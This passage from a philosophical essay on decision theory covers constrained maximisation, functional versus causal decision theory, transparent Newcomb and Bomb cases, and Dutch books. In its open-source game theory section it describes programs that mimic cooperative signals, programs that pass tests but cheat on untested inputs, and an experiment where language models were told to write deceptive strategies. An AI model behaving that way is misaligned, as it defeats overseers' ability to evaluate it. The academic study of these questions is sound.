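Both start from the payoff for mutual defection. The constrained maximiser adds what she gains by cooperating with her own kind and subtracts what she loses to exploiters. The straightforward maximiser adds what she gains by exploiting. Constraint therefore pays if

rp(u'' − u') > rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'

Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

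p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

With u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r, or 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must be above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, they must cooperate with each other more than twice as often as they mistakenly cooperate with an exploiter. When constrained maximisers are rare, they must be much better at telling partners from exploiters, because they meet few partners and many exploiters.

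The derivation leaves out meetings in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, so that one exploits the other by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) repairs Gauthier's argument by allowing for these cases. This makes little difference with the payoffs used here. If each constrained maximiser independently recognises another with probability c, and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one with probability e, the condition becomes c/e > 1 + 1/r.

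Franssen's main objection is that the argument works only for one person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. If p/q is 3, for example, each person does better by being constrained when they expect more than half the population to be constrained, but not when they expect less than half. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the formula doesn't determine which disposition a group of rational people should adopt.

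Constrained maximisation also does worse than a rival strategy proposed by the philosopher Peter Danielson. In the encyclopedia's version, a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return, including people who would cooperate whatever she did. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on hers. She does as well as a constrained maximiser against constrained maximisers, defectors and other reciprocal cooperators, but gets 1 instead of 2/3 against unconditional cooperators.

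### Functional agents in a simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates a population of this kind. Its payoffs are 10 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. These are the payoffs above on another scale. The 10,000 agents start as equal numbers of defectors, cooperators and functional agents. The defectors stand for causal agents, which is fair because a causal agent always defects in a single game.

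In each generation, the simulation pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, with a bias towards high scorers, removes 1%, with a bias towards low scorers, and changes 0.1% to a random type. Before each game, every agent receives a signal of the other player's type that is right 90% of the time. At the start, functional agents cooperate only if the signal identifies the other player as a functional agent too. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, they exploit unconditional cooperators. Their expected score in the first generation is 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they come to dominate the population.

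When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, functional agents always defected and did no better than causal agents. At about 65%, they eventually became dominant. Gauthier's condition explains why the threshold is roughly there. A 60% signal mistakes a defector for a functional agent 20% of the time, so c/e is 3, exactly the ratio at which constraint stops being advantageous if the two types are equally common and the cooperators have died out.

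The study also reports that functional agents can invade a large causal majority, but this result is weaker than it sounds, because their share first rose through random changes of type, which favour whichever type is rarer. Functional agents defected, as causal agents did, until the two groups were about equal, and only then started cooperating with each other. Without the random changes, causal agents kept their lead of about nine to one.

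Two other games gave mixed evidence. One was a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, functional agents took over quickly. With random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, they took over in three of six runs, all with predictors that were at least 68.9% accurate.

In the other game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The population contained random guessers as well as causal and functional agents. In the first round, functional agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and causal agents guessed 23.68. Functional agents eventually made up about 78% of the population. But the simulation had causal agents ignore other causal agents when estimating the average, which the study concedes is rather shallow. A causal agent could easily predict how others like her will guess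 without thinking that she influences them, so we can learn little about CDT from this game.

### Agents who only look cooperative

In the simulation, an agent's signal reveals its type, and no type sends the functional signal and then always defects. If such a mimic entered a population of functional agents, they would cooperate with it 90% of the time. It would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points a game, while functional agents average 6.7 with each other, so mimics would multiply. By the study's method of calculation, functional agents would stop cooperating once mimics made up about 44% of the population, and everyone would then get 4 points a game.

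Gauthier's condition accounts for mimics, since they raise q. If a causal agent could choose her disposition, she would prefer constraint to open defection when the condition holds, but she would rather be a successful mimic than either.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a more general result about mimicry. In their games, each player submits a computer program that receives information about the other player's program and then chooses an act. Suppose each player can always swap her program for one that looks the same to her opponent but acts differently. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their example, a program tested on a set of inputs can behave well on all of them and still cheat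 on any other input.

### Programs that read each other

If programs can read each other's code in full, cooperation can be stable. The simplest case is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough. This seems circular, because each must prove that the other will find a proof, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the proof exists. A player who replaced one copy with a program that defected against DupocBot would lose the other copy's cooperation.

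Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only partial information about its opponent, in the form of probabilities for which of eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if it put enough probability on programs with which it would cooperate. When the required probability was 80%, cooperation appeared abruptly. If the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a required probability of 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had full information. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an open question in logic, but under the opposite assumption cooperation still appears when the programs have a lot of information about each other.

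In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models write the programs themselves. Copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs that could read the opponent's code and then play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to model how a mixed population would evolve, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable.

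This experiment is a weaker test of transparency than it seems, because the programs examined each other's code most in the first match and later relied mainly on how their opponents had played. Simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation work well over ten rounds, and a causal agent has ordinary reasons to use them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how deceivers would fare in a single game.

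A causal agent could also submit DupocBot. CDT recommends doing so if she expects to face another DupocBot, because her choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. Causal theorists have no reason to dispute that these results support building cooperative agents.

### Does success make the act rational?

A causal theorist can likewise say that the simulated populations show which disposition spreads, but not which act is rational. Whenever two constrained maximisers cooperate, each would have got 1 instead of 2/3 by defecting.

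A disposition can also do well without spreading. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.4. Constrained maximisers average 0.40, more than the 0.33 they would get if everyone defected. But straightforward maximisers average 0.47 by exploiting them, so constraint would die out. A simulation that rewards relative success would therefore show constraint failing, even though at the start everyone does better than if they all defected.

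Gauthier replied to the causal theorist by assessing the disposition first. He held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone with it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as any other disposition would. Greene, who tests decision theories instead of single acts, supports this approach with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads" and so do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational one, however they justify it.

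The example supports judging rules by results, but it lacks the temptation to defect that makes the Prisoner's Dilemma hard. Someone who expects her partner to say "heads" has every reason to say it too, whereas someone who expects her partner to cooperate can gain by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a transparent player to carry out an intention if she would benefit from ignoring it. It presents conditional strategies as more convincing as designs for agents than as moves within the game. A designer can build an agent that can't go back on its strategy, but a player who can still reconsider needs a reason to cooperate now.

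## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A player who can still reconsider has the least reason to stick to a good policy when she can see that it has already worked. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, put her in this position by changing the order of events in Newcomb's problem. She opens the opaque box and sees whether it contains the $1 million before she chooses whether to take the $1,000 as well. Later authors get the same effect by making both boxes transparent.

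Gibbard and Harper imagine that a million people have played. Most found nothing in the first box and took the thousand. One per cent, or 10,000 people, found the million, and only 100 of them also took the thousand. The other 9,900, who have $1,000,000 each, explain that if they were the sort of people who would take the thousand, they wouldn't be millionaires. If everyone who found an empty box took the thousand, those who took it average about $1,101 each.

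A causal agent takes the thousand, as always. When the boxes are transparent, an evidential agent who sees the million takes the thousand too, because the probability that the million is there is 1 whatever she does. Taking the thousand is therefore worth $1,001,000 to her, compared with $1,000,000 for leaving it. The predictor foresees this and leaves her box empty, so she usually ends up with $1,000, just like the causal agent.

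Gibbard and Harper conclude that the argument from riches fails. If the wealth of one-boxers showed that one-boxing was rational, the wealth of the 9,900 would show that it was rational to leave behind the thousand they could see, and EDT would be wrong as well. An evidential theorist could reply that the 9,900 were irrational and that the predictor rewarded them for it, but causal theorists say the same about one-boxers in the original problem.

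This is a very good argument against anyone who both accepts EDT and defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. It doesn't work against the many people who would leave the thousand in both versions. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists, and many agreed after some discussion that their reasons for one-boxing applied to transparent boxes too. To refute them, Gibbard and Harper have to rely on the judgement that leaving the money would be absurd.

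### What the predictor has to forecast

An agent who sees the boxes first could leave the thousand if the million is there and take it if not, or do the reverse. Her results depend on which of these choices the predictor uses. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she averages:

| | Predictor fills the box if she would leave the thousand on seeing the million | Predictor fills the box if she would leave the thousand on seeing an empty box |
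|---|---|---|
| Always takes the thousand | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Leaves it only if the million is there | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leaves it only if the box is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Always leaves it | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The millionaires' explanation fits a predictor who forecasts what they would do on seeing the million. The best policy is then to leave the thousand beside a full box and take it beside an empty one. If the predictor instead forecasts what they would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to leave the thousand beside an empty box and take it beside a full one. This policy earns $1,001,000 in 99% of games, but in the other 1% the agent sees an empty box, must still leave the thousand, and earns nothing.

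A functional agent follows the best policy in either version. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, what she sees determines which output of her decision procedure she is choosing, but she doesn't use it to rule out outcomes that she can see haven't happened.

### Abby's four options

Yudkowsky accepts that leaving the thousand looks absurd to causal and evidential agents, but he objects to using apparent absurdity as a test of a decision rule. He imagines an agent called Abby who chooses well except when she has exactly four options. She considers a corrected rule and checks, case by case, whether its choices seem sensible by her present rule. The two rules agree when she has two, three or five options, but with four the corrected rule picks an option that seems plainly wrong to her, so she rejects it. She will reject any improvement this way, because a better rule must differ from hers somewhere,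 and its choices will look absurd to her wherever it does.

This is right as a point about method, but Abby still needs some way to discover that the mistake is hers. She might notice that her choices among four options don't fit the principle behind all her others. A causal agent who takes the visible thousand won't find such an irregularity, because that choice follows from the same principle as her others. Yudkowsky's evidence that something is wrong is that the causal agent would earlier have paid to become someone who leaves the thousand.

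The same reply could also defend absurd decision rules. Someone who always chose the alphabetically first option could say that his choices look absurd only to people with a different rule. If judgements about cases could never count against a theory, nobody could criticise him. Such judgements must therefore count for something, and a critic of Yudkowsky's view can look for a case where the judgement is much harder to give up than it is when $1,000 is at stake.

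### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill describes such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking that box means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, it told her that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

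Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, since if her procedure had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb. Let D be the amount of money whose loss she would consider as bad as burning to death. Someone disposed to take Left even when she sees the bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of losing the equivalent of D. Someone disposed to take Right nearly always loses $100. The first disposition is better if D is below $10²⁶. If the predictor erred once in a hundred cases, D would have to be below $10,000, so nearly everyone who followed FDT would take Right.

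MacAskill's objection applies even if the predictor is unrealistic. He proposes a principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the best outcome. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility for this, because nothing is uncertain. He answers the reply that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty.

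Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids leaving the visible $1,000 behind, or paying Parfit's driver once one is safely home. Anyone who accepts those choices has already rejected the principle, so it isn't a premise both sides accept. Bomb differs in that violating the principle means burning to death. Few people can imagine doing that for the sake of a good policy, though many can imagine paying $100 or $1,000.

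### Replies to Bomb

MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his essay points out that this matters. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent can take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The predictor will then nearly always leave the bomb out, and in the rare case that it errs, the real agent pays $100 and lives. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The case then works like the version of transparent boxes where the agent must leave the thousand beside an empty box, and the objection stands.

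Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, gives a more general answer. He thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge a rule by how well it does across all the cases this procedure can produce. Bomb's error rate implies that other outcomes were possible, and someone disposed to take Left would almost always have met one of them. Taking Left is the best policy by the probabilities that define the problem.

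MacAskill finds this standard unattractive. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. He thinks a theory that judges by her earlier probabilities would have her choose avocado. Demski replies that a policy can assign different acts to different information. The policy of eating whichever she turns out to prefer was the best one even before she tasted either. This answers the sandwich case, where using new information never makes anyone worse off, but in Bomb it does, because the predictor responds to how the agent would use what she sees.

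*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues more firmly that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if we assume that the agent and predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill can accept that dependence and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to take Left after she has seen the bomb.

Some defenders add that an agent who sees a bomb may be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. As in the argument of Cooper and colleagues, this could give even a causal agent a reason to take Left. But how likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she is going to do:

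- If she takes Left, the real agent hardly ever sees a bomb, so someone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation.
- If she takes Right, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, and she is about equally likely to be either.

An agent who expects to take Right would therefore accept a 50% chance of a horrible death to save someone $100. The argument supports Left only for agents who were going to take it anyway.

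The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the argument altogether in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He says we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she isn't the simulation. He adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the real agent's money.

He also describes a case that Demski's answer does not make easier to accept. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes an agent only if it predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no further benefit. Waking up is very good for her. In Bomb, almost nobody with the recommended disposition has to burn, but here nearly everyone with it wakes up, enjoys thirty years of life and then has to cut off her leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker,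 except that the agent loses far more. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay for a rescue that has already happened must either accept the amputation or explain why the size of the loss matters when the policy is worth having in both cases.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never face a similar choice. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers usually don't target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid that. He admits that neither side can prove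 its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz grants that functional agents do better if we count the situations that their dispositions get them into or keep them out of. But if we compare people who face the same threat, or who see the same boxes, causal agents do better. They lose $1 and avoid ruin, and they leave the transparent boxes with $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. In a discussion below his post, Schwarz says that a better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He concedes that he can't prove this either. In Demski's test, by contrast, how an agent came to face a problem is part of the problem.

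Another of his cases applies specifically to FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist at all. If FDT recommended childlessness, his father might not have had him, so FDT recommends that he have children. Nobody has predicted anything about the man or responded to his disposition. The recommendation comes from treating his father's decision as another output of the same procedure, so a theory that accounts only for how others respond to the agent can avoid it.

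MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two people are following the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but if people in that country use it the other way round, the machines compute the same thing and write it differently. A commenter on the post by Bentham's Bulldog replies that on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, both calculators implement the same algorithm under different labels.

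A related objection concerns FDT's distinction between predictors and mere causes. Suppose some physical state both inclines people to one-box and directly causes money to be in the box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose an agent observes the state, works out what the player will do and fills the box accordingly. FDT recommends one-boxing. MacAskill imagines making that agent gradually simpler, until it hardly understands what it is doing. At some point FDT's recommendation must switch from one-boxing to two-boxing, although almost nothing about the case has changed.

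A functional agent could make this change less abrupt by being unsure whether the forecast depends on her procedure. The values she calculates would then change gradually, even though her choice would still switch at a threshold. But this requires there to be a fact about whether the forecast depends on her procedure, and MacAskill's calculator example is meant to cast doubt on that.

### Paying for an intention

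Kavka's toxin puzzle separates a disposition from the act in another way. A billionaire pays an agent for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not she drinks it. She can check her account before she has to drink, just as a player can see the million in a transparent box, and causal and evidential agents both decline to drink.

But the billionaire rewards her intention at midnight, whereas Newcomb's predictor acts on a prediction of what she will do. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and then changes her mind keeps the million and stays well. The best disposition would therefore be to form the intention easily and drop it just as easily.

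An agent who knows herself well can't take advantage of this, because she can't intend what she doesn't expect to do. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a side bet that would give her a reason to drink. She can then get the money only by being someone who will drink, which makes the puzzle much like Parfit's hitchhiker.

Kavka thought that intentions depend on reasons for acting, so a person can't form one merely because having it would be beneficial. If he is right, an agent who decides each act by its effects may be unable to adopt the most beneficial disposition, however much she wants to. Gauthier and McClennen hold that she should keep to the plan and drink. Their view seems more plausible when keeping to the plan means a day of illness than when it means taking the bomb.

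### Choosing a policy by its causal effects

Someone who wants to evaluate policies doesn't have to accept FDT's impossible suppositions about mathematics. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on how AI systems should choose, proposes policy-based causal decision theory. It uses only ordinary causal links. The value of doing a in decision problem D is

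EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Cr is the agent's credence, U is her utility, and π(D, a) is the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does a in D. A causal agent would apply the "do" operation to her act, but Barnett's agent applies it to whatever makes her act as she does, then traces the effects on her act and on anyone who has examined her.

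Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code. The code can influence a predictor who reads it, and this requires no backward causation.

What an agent should do therefore depends on its history. Suppose two graduate students each build an agent to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's. If both students copied a complete algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the policy of both agents, and each should cooperate. But if the professor only told them to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to choose the same one, neither agent's policy affects the other's, so both should defect even though they reason identically. Similarly, Barnett's agent would have no reason to leave the thousand she can see if the predictor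 had worked out her choice without any causal connection to her code.

Where there is a connection, she leaves it, because she doesn't update on anything she observes between the formation of her policy and her act. Barnett illustrates this with a case called the Curious Benefactor. A psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid after tails. It lands tails. A causal or evidential agent keeps her money. Barnett's agent treats the toss as still open and calculates:

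- Pay: ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50
- Refuse: $0

She hands over $5 for the sake of a million that she knows she won't receive. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for this in the case itself, and relies on Parfit's hitchhiker to show that ignoring an observation can be a virtue. The hitchhiker gives only limited support, because the hitchhiker who pays has already benefited from being a payer, while the person who pays the psychologist never will.

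Barnett also shows that the policy view needs a restriction, because it isn't always rational to behave as though one had bound oneself. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to someone, but she gets a $100 discount if she registered her interest last year. Joining gains her $50 if she registered and loses her $50 if she didn't. If she can't remember whether she registered, she shouldn't just assume that she did. If her credence that she registered is p, joining has an expected value of $100p − $50, so she should join only if p is at least one half. Barnett gets this result by letting the policy cover only the act being chosen now, not the earlier act of registering.

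### When the best disposition and the rational act differ

MacAskill thinks we can have the advantages of both approaches by evaluating acts, dispositions, rules and character separately. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the right option of each kind is the one with the best expected effects. An agent who can still influence the predictor should become someone who would leave the thousand. When she later sees the million and leaves the thousand, she acts irrationally from a rational disposition. MacAskill avoids Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" because he doesn't think any single thing is both rational and irrational.

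On this view, CDT and EDT are standards for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, in much of their case for FDT, seem to ask which procedure an agent would do best to run. MacAskill thinks the best procedure would be a messy set of rules of thumb that varied with the world and with the agent's computing power. Schwarz adds that a designer could often get the same benefits by changing what an agent cares about. For example, a causal agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay him, so she refuses, and a blackmailer who can predict this leaves her alone. Schwarz accepts that his own causal agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in our world.

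Global CDT fits most people's reactions to the whole range of cases. Its drawback is that it gives someone who wants a single rule to live by one standard for what to be and another for what to do, even if, as Parfit argued, the two don't contradict each other.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to give her that rule without calling the resulting acts rational. It proposes that she commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. When she later pays the driver or leaves the thousand, her choice may be irrational by the standards of decision theory, but she thinks of it as loyalty to her past self. In Bomb, the committed agent weeps and reaches for Right before finally taking Left. The author doubts that this is the deepest account and presents it mainly as a way for the two sides to agree on what to do.

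This makes it easier to understand how a person could take Left, but the essay overstates the case for the commitment when it says that making it is tautologically good. Soares and Fallenstein's result about self-modification implies that, by causal standards, the commitment is good to make only for predictions the agent can still influence. The essay replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough to tell whether they would make such a commitment. That is probably true of most people, but not of the agent in Bomb. If the predictor died before she thought of committing herself, her commitment came too late to affect whether the box contained a bomb, and by CDT's standard she should have made an exception for that prediction.

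## The adversarial offer: how a causal agent can be made to lose money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which a causal agent pays for something that will probably leave her poorer, although she could keep her money by doing nothing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer leaves with less money than a one-boxer but with more than she brought. The traveller in the desert and the victims of blackmail do lose something, but only because someone abandons or threatens them. Eve could have refused every piece of the apple, but her trouble requires infinitely many choices.

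### One of the boxes always looks like a bargain

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, which cost $1 each. A buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. They both think his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and she has no coin or other device whose result he couldn't foresee. Her profit depends on what he predicted:

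| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A box she buys contains money only if the seller was wrong about her, so her average gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential agent makes this calculation before choosing and buys nothing, as Gloria would.

A causal agent instead uses the credences she already has about the prediction. Let p1, p2 and p0 be her credences that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. Then:

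- P(money in B1) = p2 + p0
- P(money in B2) = p1 + p0

Because p1, p2 and p0 add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them must be one half or more. She therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box. This holds whatever she believes about the prediction, so she always buys a box. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

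The seller can profit even if he predicts correctly only 51% of the time, by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at $1.01 or more, but the seller pays out only 99 cents on average. Most people are somewhat predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

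### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Suppose the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will pay, and she can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes.

The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance, though she may not know which one. On Monday she treats this purchase like any other future event, so she expects to lose $0.25 on it, as an onlooker would. She therefore pays the $0.20. If she had refused on both days, she would have lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

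An agent who followed evidential decision theory on Monday but expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem lies in Tuesday's purchase, not in how she reasons on Monday.

This loss is harder to excuse than a two-boxer's. In Joyce's story, Rachel said that Irene was rich because she had better options. Someone disposed to refuse the seller's boxes also has better options, since both boxes probably contain $3, but she takes none of that money. She just keeps the money she brought, and the causal buyer could have done the same.

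In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that the agent changes her mind because she can no longer influence the prediction. That explanation isn't available here, because the seller made his prediction before the buyer made either choice. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the only difference is that she evaluates her purchase one way when it is in the future and another way when she is choosing it. Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces such losses to the idea that an agent has a special perspective on her own acts, from which she can ignore evidence that any observer would use.

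A seller who could predict causal agents would have a good reason to make them the adversarial offer. A causal theorist may not worry about Newcomb's problem, by contrast, because nobody is likely to give away millions.

It is less clear how much a Dutch book proves. Demski's essay *Dutch-Booking CDT* notes that CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent but that only CDT is vulnerable to this kind of Dutch book, and it leaves open how persuasive that should be. Evidential agents also pay to avoid their own later choices. For example, they pay $2,000 not to see the light in Newcomb Coin Toss. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against some evidential agents, using a puzzle about memory loss. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency, any theory that meets two attractive postulates will be dynamically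 inconsistent. If so, dynamic inconsistency is a poor reason to prefer one theory to the other. But the case against CDT does not rest only on dynamic inconsistency, because the causal buyer loses money on average even if the seller comes only on Tuesday.

### Insuring a Newcomb choice

Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, in which a bet on the predictor follows a choice of boxes, also brings out a conflict between single choices and whole plans. A plan that combines a choice of boxes with a bet has the following payoffs:

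| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Two-boxers often argue that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows that a particular alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed replies that this principle should then apply to series of acts too, and that a causal agent who chooses step by step violates it by betting that the forecast was right. Neal notes that Ahmed accepts that evidential agents are open to the same complaint. Ahmed's point is that the complaint can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

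If the agent could choose a whole plan, she would reject both plans that bet on a right forecast, since each is worse than another plan whatever the predictor did. But she couldn't settle on either of the other two. If she leans towards two-boxing, she thinks the predictor probably foresaw it, so one-boxing with the same bet looks better, but once she leans towards one-boxing, two-boxing looks better.

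In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a coin so that the agent can settle on a plan. The only plan she can now rationally choose is to let the coin pick the boxes and then bet that the forecast was wrong. On average, this plan pays $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but can only guess how it will land, so the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the plan is worth $75. If she instead chooses step by step, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT has her take one box and bet that the forecast was right, which pays $125.

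Being able to fix all her choices at once would have saved Eve in Satan's apple, but here it costs the agent $50. According to Schwarz, this is because someone who controls both choices can't rationally intend to take one box, and the predictor foresees this and gives her worse prospects. So an agent can have good reason not to follow the plan that would be rational if she could make all her choices at once.

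### Which kind of consistency does CDT violate?

The answer depends on the version of CDT and on what consistency requires. Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent supposes she will choose it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, since it still looks better to someone who is sure she will two-box. Schwarz compares two versions of CDT that use this idea. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable option, while best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, allows only the best of them.

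He then considers four conditions for agents whose basic desires are stable and who receive no relevant news from outside between their choices:

| | What it requires | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | If she could rationally choose a plan in advance, she can rationally carry out each step | Holds, with possible rare exceptions | Fails |
| Expected utility | If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts once she has done the earlier ones | Fails | Fails |
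| Continuation | If she could rationally choose a plan at the start, she can rationally choose the rest of it after doing the first part | Holds | Fails |
| Ratification | If a plan is ratifiable, each of its acts still has the highest expected utility, supposing that she follows the plan, once she has done the earlier ones | Holds, with possible rare exceptions | Holds, with possible rare exceptions |

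Newcomb Insurance violates the expected utility condition. For someone who is sure she will take one box, the best plan is to take both and bet that the forecast was wrong, because that would pay $175. But if she takes both boxes, she will think the predictor foresaw it, and the bet will look bad. Schwarz sees no reason for a causal theorist to accept the expected utility condition, since a plan may have the highest expected utility only while the agent expects not to follow it.

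The version with the coin violates the implementation condition under best-equilibrium CDT. Permissive CDT avoids this violation because it also allows the agent to toss the coin when she chooses step by step. The possible exceptions are cases where she can't tell which of two equally good acts she would choose later.

Schwarz uses another case to show that best-equilibrium CDT violates the continuation condition. An agent may press one button and later another. If a perfect predictor foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If it foresaw any other choice, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan, so best-equilibrium CDT initially recommends it. But once she has pressed the first button, stopping is also ratifiable and pays $12, so the theory now tells her to stop.

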